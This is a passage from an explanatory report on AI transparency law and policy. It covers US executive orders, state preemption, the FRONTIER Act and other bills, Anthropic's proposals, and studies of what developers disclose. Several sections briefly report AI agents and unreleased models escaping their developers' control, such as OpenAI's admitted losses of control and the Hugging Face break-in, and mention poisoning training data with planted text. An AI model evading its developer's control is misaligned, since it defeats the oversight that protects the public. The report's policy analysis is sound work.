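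Gallagher doubts that audits are enough, because an auditor can check a company only against existing standards. She expects Anthropic would probably pass an audit of its compliance framework, which she thinks the company designed to be easy to satisfy. She prefers the model of American accounting, in which an independent expert body writes the standards under a federal regulator's oversight. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised on the Carnegie report and has since joined OpenAI, has argued that SB 53's lack of prescribed standards may be a strength, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to define the best ones. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write technical standards, but doesn't think the companies should either.

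## Federal policy in the United States since 2025

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI. Gallagher favours an independent standard-setter overseen by a federal regulator, which would require an act of Congress. President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025 and did not replace its reporting duty. His administration has since tried to stop states from regulating AI developers. It has also asked developers for documents when buying their products, and for voluntary early access to their models.

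### What federal buyers ask for

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means the model answers factual questions accurately and indicates when an answer is uncertain. "Ideological neutrality" means the developer doesn't deliberately build partisan judgements into the model's answers, unless users ask for those judgements or can readily find out about them. One problem Trump cited was a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope and of Vikings when users asked for pictures.

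There is no agreed test for neutrality, so vendors can meet the second principle by disclosing any ideological judgements. A developer might disclose its evaluations or its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. Under this wording, a model with a deliberate slant could still qualify if users could easily discover it.

In December 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to apply the order. Its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), requires an agency buying a language model to request at least four things: the acceptable-use policy, a model, system or data card, user guides, and a way to report answers that break the principles. Large developers already publish most of this for their customers, so the minimum adds little to what they disclose.

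An agency can ask for more if the planned use calls for it, for example when the public will use the model. It can request the system prompt, a description of the content filters, the results of tests for political bias and details of any training done abroad. It can also ask what the vendor changed to comply with the rules of any non-federal government. A developer that adjusted its model for Colorado or EU rules might therefore have to disclose this to an agency under a president who opposes such rules.

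The government enforces these requirements through contracts. If a vendor refuses to fix a violation, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. But many agencies buy through resellers, who can pass on only what the developer gives them. The guidance exempts national security systems and doesn't strictly apply to models that agencies obtain free under an open-source licence. It doesn't require anyone to publish the documents, and it expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. The Department of Energy (2026) turned the guidance into a mandatory purchasing policy in May 2026.

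A critic writing in Lawfare argues that the choice of training data strongly influences a model's slant, so buyers need to know where the data came from. The minimum list doesn't guarantee that they will find out, because a vendor can supply a model card instead of a data card. The critic also doubts that the White House applies its principles evenly. A coalition that included the critic's organisation had warned the budget office that using or buying xAI's Grok violated the administration's own neutrality requirement.

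### The campaign against state laws

House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into the 2025 budget bill. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act while Congress was still debating the moratorium.

The administration then tried to discourage state laws without Congress. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended limiting AI funding for states whose rules might make that funding less effective. In December, Trump signed an order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined funding restrictions for states with "onerous" AI laws. The order also required the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress pass a light-touch national law.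 According to CSIS, this proposal would override existing and future state AI laws.

An executive order cannot repeal or suspend a state statute. Under the Constitution, a state law gives way only if it conflicts with the Constitution itself, a treaty, an act of Congress or a regulation that an agency issued with authority from Congress. The Justice Department's task force has to persuade a judge that such a conflict exists, and until it does, developers must comply with the state law.

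The task force would probably rely on the Constitution, since there is no federal AI statute to invoke. It could argue that a disclosure law compels speech, as xAI argues in its case against California, or that the law burdens trade between states. The second argument looks weak against SB 53, which treats developers from California and elsewhere alike. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to California's rules for pork sold in the state.

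Funding conditions could work faster, since a state may back down before any court rules. But Congress controls federal spending, so an agency can add a condition only if the statute behind the grant allows it. The conditions must also be clear to states when they accept the money. The threat has not stopped the largest states so far. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the December order, and Illinois passed a stricter law the following summer.

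In August 2026, the Justice Department filed in support of xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which make fake nude pictures of real people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The case wasn't about transparency. A month earlier, the administration had proposed a measure against state laws that it considers ideological, singling out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

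### Voluntary testing before release

The administration became more interested in safety after Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model in April 2026. Mythos could find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the White House was considering an order under which powerful models would be released only "after they've been proven safe". The order Trump signed around the start of June was much weaker, making it voluntary for companies to give the government access to a model before release.

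The testing falls largely to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that the Biden administration set up as the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and in 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It assesses what their models can do and what that means for national security.

The government gets more from these agreements than from Biden's order in one respect, because CAISI can run tests itself and may find something that the company missed. Biden's order required companies to report the results of their own tests. But a company can decline CAISI's testing, and the public sees only what the company or CAISI chooses to publish. Testing before release may also come too late for models used internally, such as the unreleased one in the Hugging Face break-in.

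The federal government also has stronger powers. On 12 June it issued an export-control directive that blocked people who weren't US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

### Two bills for the Federal Trade Commission

Several members of Congress want to make disclosure mandatory. Democratic Representative Don Beyer introduced H.R. 8094 in March 2026 with Republican Mike Lawler and fellow Democrat Sara Jacobs. The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) a year to write detailed rules.

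The bill covers a model if it has more than 10 million monthly users or downloads, took more than 10^26 operations to train, or performs well at tasks that pose significant risks. The first test could cover a popular model trained with far less computing power than SB 53's threshold. Fully open-source models are exempt.

Developers would describe the sources, size and make-up of their training data, and say whether they collect data from users. They would also publish the model's limitations, its scores on standard tests, and information about the computing power used. They would have to explain how the model handles risky questions, including those about medicine, weapons, elections, loans and hiring.

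This information would appear on the developer's website and on a central FTC page, which would make companies easier to compare. More sensitive material would go only to the FTC. Developers could redact details for security or to comply with federal law, but the bill doesn't list trade secrets as a ground for redaction. This omission would give the public more information than SB 53 does, but it would also give a company like xAI a better argument that the government was taking its property.

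The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) presents H.R. 8094 as a way to help consumers, especially where models influence decisions about loans, housing, law enforcement and similar matters. The bill has no clause overriding state law, so AB 2013 and SB 53 would stay in force alongside it. The House sent the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 26 March, and Legisletter's *H.R. 8094* (2026) listed no later action as of June.

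On 24 September two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Brian Schatz, and two Republicans, Katie Britt and James Lankford, announced their own transparency bill. It would have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies, according to *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026). An earlier letter from the same senators, quoted by the Office of Sen. Britt, suggests what they want. In it, they called model and system cards the closest thing AI has to "nutrition labels" and urged companies to keep monitoring their models and disclose new safety developments, which a card written at release can't cover.

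### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposals come from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call (2026) reported on 4 June that they and four colleagues had released a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Its transparency rules resemble SB 53's, including the same $500 million revenue threshold and 15-day deadline for incident reports.

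The draft would also impose a three-year ban on state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI and enforce laws that apply to everyone, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The ban would plainly cover SB 53, and probably AB 2013, since that law is about the data used to build a model. House Democrats' AI commission opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

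Seven weeks later, the same six members introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, a narrower bill based on the draft's frontier provisions. The table compares it with the other two House proposals.

| | H.R. 8094 | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers publish | Training data, information on computing power, limitations, test results | Safety framework, report with each new frontier model | Safety framework, report with each new frontier model, redacted audit reports |
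| Government receives | Sensitive details, sent to the FTC | Incident reports within 15 days and audit reports, sent to CAISI | Incident reports within 72 hours, summaries of internal-use risk and unredacted documents, sent to the Commerce Department |
| Outside checks | None required | Licensed auditors | Yearly audit for large developers, licensed evaluators for the largest |
| State laws displaced | None | Laws targeting AI development, for three years | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date |
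| Progress | In committee since 26 March | Released as a draft on 4 June | In two committees since 23 July |

The FRONTIER Act goes further than SB 53. It counts spending as well as sales, so a start-up that spent $3 billion on AI over three years and took in $60 million would need a safety framework, though California doesn't require one. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks. Any loss of control of a frontier model would count as a critical safety incident, even if nobody were hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in, along with many of the other losses of control that it later admitted to California.

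Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a government-licensed evaluator. Unlike an Illinois auditor, the evaluator would judge whether the company's precautions are good enough, and would do so at least every six months. The standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. Honest evaluators could disagree completely about whether a model meets it, because they would have to weigh benefits such as faster drug research against risks such as a small chance of a pandemic.

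An evaluator could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe, which would give it a reason to be strict even though the developer hires it. The bill would weaken this incentive by protecting evaluators from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model's development or use.

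The bill had not moved beyond its two committees when LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded its status in September.

### Which state laws would survive

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the state laws the act would preempt. Requirements for training-data summaries, labels on AI-generated content and Colorado's notices would mostly remain in force, because they don't concern catastrophic risk. California could also continue its lawsuit against OpenAI, since the Unfair Competition Law applies to every business. SB 53's whistleblower protection would probably remain in force too, because the preemption clause covers disclosures by developers, not by their employees.

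The clause has two drafting problems. It bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new" obligations, and California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 aren't new. The bill also displaces state laws as soon as it takes effect, but gives large developers a year to publish their federal frameworks. For most of that year, a company might not have to follow any published framework in the United States.

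The bill would also ban state disclosure rules for developers of AI models of any size, though its own duties would start at 10^26 operations. The Commerce Department could raise that threshold but not lower it. If companies keep building stronger models with less computing power, as Anthropic did in 2026, neither the department nor a state could require safety reports on models below the threshold until Congress passed another law.

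### Proposals from Anthropic and its critics

Anthropic has circulated its own bill in Congress, and Politico published the text on 16 October 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators would need no licence, and that the government could block a model only by convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered this weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws, but the company conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

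Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined tougher legislation the next month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. It would also place evaluators inside the companies, where they could see internal models long before a release report described them. Companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain.

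A waiting period works only if the government knows how much of the development work AI is doing. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in October that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. The proposal is not yet a bill. None of the disclosures in SB 53 specifically covers this use of AI, although a company that lets models do most of its research may soon have staff who can't fully explain how its next model was made.

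Democrats proposed two more plans in October. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and a catastrophic-risk framework from the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee.

### One national rule or a federal minimum

Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* reports that developers want to follow one set of disclosure rules instead of several in states such as California, New York and Colorado. Obernolte promises them "clear rules of the road" in The Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. A national regulator would have other advantages, because companies release the same model in every state and the federal government has classified knowledge of weapons and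 hacking that California's emergency office lacks. But companies would save less from a single set of rules for frontier models, because the three state laws are already so similar.

Opponents mostly accept a federal law but want it to set a minimum that states can exceed. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups warned against trading strong state laws for weaker federal standards. They also wanted the government, not the companies, to set binding safety standards, because the companies had not been open about losing control of unreleased models.

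The FRONTIER Act is stronger on paper than the state laws it would replace, so that warning applies less to it than to the White House's recommendations. A better objection is that replacing state laws would deprive Congress of a source of ideas. CSIS argues that states have been testing approaches that federal legislators can borrow, and the bill is an example. Its 72-hour deadline already appears in New York and Illinois law, and its audit section closely follows the Illinois statute, including the developer's right to restrict note-taking.

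The June draft's three-year limit offers one compromise, since states could act again if the federal rules proved too weak. Another would be to displace state duties only for the models that federal law covers. Companies would then have a single set of rules for their largest models, and states could still require developers of smaller models to disclose what they know about them.

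## What companies disclose, and whether disclosure changes conduct

Legislators in Washington, Brussels and the states hope that requiring developers to describe their precautions will lead them to take better ones. Researchers have measured fairly well what developers publish, but they have much less evidence that disclosure changes what developers do.

### A hundred questions for each company

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about each company's flagship model. They drew the indicators from research on AI transparency and had outside reviewers check them. Thirty-four indicators cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power. Thirty cover the model itself, including its abilities and risks, and 36 cover its use after release. A company earns one point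 for each sufficient answer. One indicator, for example, is whether the company discloses the name of its web crawler and how a website can opt out.

Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. They then sent each company its results and let it correct or add to them, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Top score | Who gathered the information |
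|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers, from public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six |

The average score fell by 17 points between the last two editions, but the researchers had also changed the test. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and some became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for saying that its model was capable of "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had trained for in post-training. How the researchers gathered information also mattered. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, compared with 25 for those that left the researchers to search.

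Comparing the same companies over time removes one of these problems. Six have appeared in every edition:

| Company | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 35 |
| Average | 36 | 43 |

The average score for these six companies rose over two years, even though some questions got harder. But Amazon and the Israeli developer AI21 Labs account for all of the rise. The average for the other four fell from about 45 to 38, and Meta and OpenAI went from the two highest scores to the two lowest. Some of that decline was unrelated to the questions, since OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power and Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

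### What stays secret

Companies did best on safeguards for those who build on their models (75% of the available points). They earned 69% on usage policies and on how they release models. They did worst on the size and make-up of their training data (15%), how people use their models (25%) and computing power (26%). Twelve of the 13 published tests of what their models can do, but only four published tests of the risks at release. None disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data.

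Commercial incentives explain much of what companies disclose. Good test scores attract customers and terms of use help a company defend itself in court, but a list of data sources may help a copyright owner sue it.

Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 indicators by saying the information was proprietary. Google argued more specifically that rivals could combine figures on computing power and model size with other disclosures to work out its methods, and that details of its data could help someone plant harmful text in it.

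IBM scored 95 and earned every point on data and computing power, which shows that a company can answer these questions and stay in business. But this doesn't refute Google's position, because IBM had less to protect than the developer of a frontier model. IBM estimated that its model cost about $10 million to build.

Ten of the 23 companies that Wan and colleagues approached did not take part and received no score. One said it was not an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third company thought this kind of transparency was unsuitable for companies that sell to businesses, though the three highest scorers all sell to businesses.

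These results are now a year old. They cover models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which came out before SB 53 and the EU's duties for developers took effect.

### Grading safety as well as openness

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and covers more than disclosure. In June 2026, seven outside experts reviewed evidence about nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Each expert graded only the areas they knew and chose how to weight the indicators. The institute then averaged the grades. Anthropic ranked first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

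All nine companies got a better grade for sharing information than for "existential safety", which means preparing to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic, for example, got a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety. The information-sharing grade also covers a company's lobbying, the voluntary codes it has signed, and whether it endorsed a statement against building superintelligence that the institute organised. A company could therefore publish everything it knows and still lose marks for disagreeing with the institute, so the gap between the grades doesn't necessarily show that companies are better at talking about safety than at working on it.

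The experts also relied mostly on public documents. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are true. It sent every company a survey to fill the gaps. The four that did not return it (Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) took the bottom four places. They may be less careful than the others, or just less willing to answer questions.

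SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates only the safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applied SaferAI's method to 12 of them, using 65 weighted criteria for how a company identifies, analyses, reduces and governs risks. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions and 100% if the company's measures are exemplary, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). The 12 frameworks scored between 8% and 35%, with a median of 18%. Because the method rates written frameworks, a careful company with a short one would score badly and might rank below a careless company with a well-written one.

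SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's grades aren't fully independent of these ratings, because the institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to assess frameworks.

### Has the law made a difference?

One way to look for an effect is to check whether developers mention the law at all. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) searched Hugging Face for the Act's name, number and abbreviations in September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. The search covered 4.2 million "cards", the pages on which people describe the models, datasets and applications they share, along with a million discussions and 73 million records of changes. Two people sorted the results by hand and discarded more than half, mostly because "AIA" is also the code for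 Arosi, a language of the Solomon Islands.

Only 1,394 cards, about one in 3,000, mentioned the Act. Four-fifths of these made a short statement about compliance, typically that the model complied or that users were responsible for complying, without explaining how. Nine cards claimed that the Act didn't apply. One of them attributed the threshold of 10^23 operations to the Act, though it comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines. Users alleged a violation in 15 discussions, but one person had started ten of them, and others reported that person as a spammer in three.

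A few developers changed their conduct. One wrote that it had retired two versions of the image model Stable Diffusion, partly in anticipation of the Act's requirements. The requirements contributed to the withdrawal of those versions, not to better documentation.

The low figure is weak evidence about whether developers obey the Act. A developer can publish a proper training-data summary without naming the law behind it, and a card that names the law may be wrong. Most models on Hugging Face are probably too small or specialised to count as general-purpose, and many of the rest qualify for the open-source exemption. Hugging Face doesn't host the leading closed models. The study also covers only English-language pages at one point in time, so it can't show change. A 2026 study by Kapitsaki, which Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite, is better evidence of poor documentation. Only 3.5% of the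 11,682 popular dataset cards it examined described the source of the data.

The Future of Life Institute graded eight of its nine companies both in winter 2025, before SB 53 took effect, and in July 2026, which allows a rough comparison over time. Meta's overall grade rose, those of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell, and the other three stayed the same. Axios took the July report as a sign that voluntary safety measures were eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

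The lower grades can't reliably be attributed to SB 53. The institute had added indicators on military use and serious incidents, either of which could lower a company's grade, and a new expert had joined the panel. Eight companies are also too few to separate the law's effect from that of other events in those months.

The frameworks show clearer signs of legal influence. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Wan and colleagues point out that Google added harmful manipulation to its framework, one of the four risks that the EU's code of practice requires signatories to address. But the institute's reviewers found that some frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who makes decisions. The law seems to have changed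 what companies write about more than how firmly they commit.

Signing the EU code is a poor indicator of how open a company is. Signatories averaged 45 in Wan and colleagues' index and non-signatories averaged 34, but excluding IBM shrinks the gap from 11 points to 4. The code can't have caused the gap, because it was published after the companies had prepared their reports. Mistral signed the whole code and scored 18. A company can sign and still score low because most of what signatories write under the code is confidential.

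A stronger study would apply the same checklist to system cards from before and after January 2026, and compare models above SB 53's threshold with models below it. If only the cards for models above the threshold improved, the law would be the likely cause. Anthropic already publishes cards for models that the law doesn't cover, so some of this disclosure would happen without it. Researchers would struggle to sort models into the two groups, because computing power is one of the things companies disclose least.

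### How disclosure is supposed to work

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil examined 18 disclosure policies in their 2007 book *Full Disclosure*. In their account, disclosure improves a company's conduct only if people notice the information, understand it and change what they do as a result. The company must then notice the change and find it worthwhile to improve. They argue that disclosure works best when it fits into decisions people already make.

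A well-known example of disclosure is the hygiene grade in restaurant windows, which Los Angeles County introduced in 1998. Diners see the grade while choosing where to eat and can easily go elsewhere. In 2003, Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20% after the grades began. But in 2019, Daniel Ho and colleagues reanalysed the effect with better data and found that the result did not hold up, because a large salmonella outbreak in southern California before the grades began had distorted the comparison. Correcting that estimate took 16 years, even though the policy was simple, so the effect of SB 53 is unlikely to be clear soon.

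Evidence for disclosure also comes from outside the restaurant industry. The studies that California cited in its climate case found that mandatory reporting reduced emissions. But every company's emissions can be measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide, and there is no similar unit for the risk that a model escapes its developer's control.

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandated disclosure usually fails because people face far too many disclosures, most of them too long and difficult, and often don't want to make the careful decisions that disclosures are meant to inform. Legislators keep adding more because disclosure costs the state little and offends hardly anyone. Chatbot users who have never read the terms of use are unlikely to read a two-hundred-page system card.

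This is a strong objection to disclosure meant for consumers, but much of what AI developers publish has other readers:

- **Business buyers** have a reason to ask questions, because they take on some of a model's risks. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 in Wan and colleagues' index, and the other nine averaged 29. All four also wrote their own reports, which tends to raise scores, and Amazon got only 39. So customers may be part of the explanation, but three unusually open companies account for most of the gap.
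- **Investors** could avoid a company whose weak precautions make lawsuits likely. They need to hear of problems early, though, and it took a lawsuit to reveal how often OpenAI had lost control of its agents.
- **Researchers** can catch a misleading test result if they can repeat the test. Only IBM and AI21 Labs released what outsiders need to rerun their tests of a model's abilities, and only IBM did so for tests of risk.
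- **Regulators and courts** need only one official or lawyer to read a document closely. The Midas Project built its complaint against OpenAI on one line in a table, and California is suing over what the company told the public about its testing.

That last route looks the most promising for AI because it doesn't depend on millions of people changing their habits. But it works only when a company has made a written commitment specific enough to break, and often only after something has gone wrong.

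Disclosure might also change conduct before anyone reads it. A developer that has to summarise its risk assessment must first carry one out, and someone inside the company may not like what it finds. The senators who made lenders explain their refusals in 1976 hoped for a similar effect. Wan and colleagues report that their 2024 edition led companies to set up internal processes for answering its questions.

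More disclosure does not necessarily mean better conduct. At the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments had published nothing about how they protected their model weights. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies had published something. Wan and colleagues credit some of the improvement to the index itself, because companies disclosed new information to answer it. This evidence does not show that any company now protects its weights better.

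Ben-Shahar and Schneider's complaint about length may also matter less than it did in 2014, because software can now do much of the reading. For the six companies that wrote no report, Wan and colleagues had an AI agent search for the same information as their own team. On average, the agent found information the team had missed on 13 indicators per company and missed information the team had found on 8. The agent also returned irrelevant material, so experts still had to check its work. A buyer could use such an agent to compare ten system cards in an afternoon, but not to determine whether the claims in them are true.

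### Three ways it can go wrong

Disclosure can help people who would misuse it. Google's worry about planted text is reasonable, since an attacker who knows which websites a developer collects from knows where to plant it. The usual solution is to give different readers different levels of detail, as the EU's documentation form does. Not every security topic needs secrecy. Anthropic and Google both cite the need to protect their methods, yet both published enough about protecting their weights to earn the point. Harm to a company's competitive position is a weaker reason to withhold information than harm to the public, although the two overlap if a rival could use the information to build a dangerous model sooner.

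Companies may also promise less once breaking a promise can cost them money. OpenAI and Anthropic now have separate, less specific frameworks for legal purposes, which suggests that this is already happening. But the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored at a median of 18% date from before SB 53 took effect, so the law can't be the main reason such documents are vague. Voluntary promises were also easy to drop, and the Future of Life Institute notes that some companies now make their pledges to pause conditional on what competitors do. Legislatures can respond by specifying what a promise must contain, and New York goes slightly further in this direction than California because it requires more detail.

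Reports that nobody can check are the hardest problem. Wan and colleagues' index would give a false statement the same point as a true one, and SB 53 provides for no routine inspections that would expose the false one. The weakness extends beyond California. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

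Defenders of disclosure can answer that a false report still creates a record, which an employee can contradict and a court can use to punish the developer. Illinois will also require yearly audits from 2028. In the meantime, more developers could publish the code and questions for some of their risk tests, as IBM does, so that anyone with access to the model can repeat them. This would not work for tests about biological weapons, because the questions may themselves be dangerous, or for models that only the developer's staff can use.
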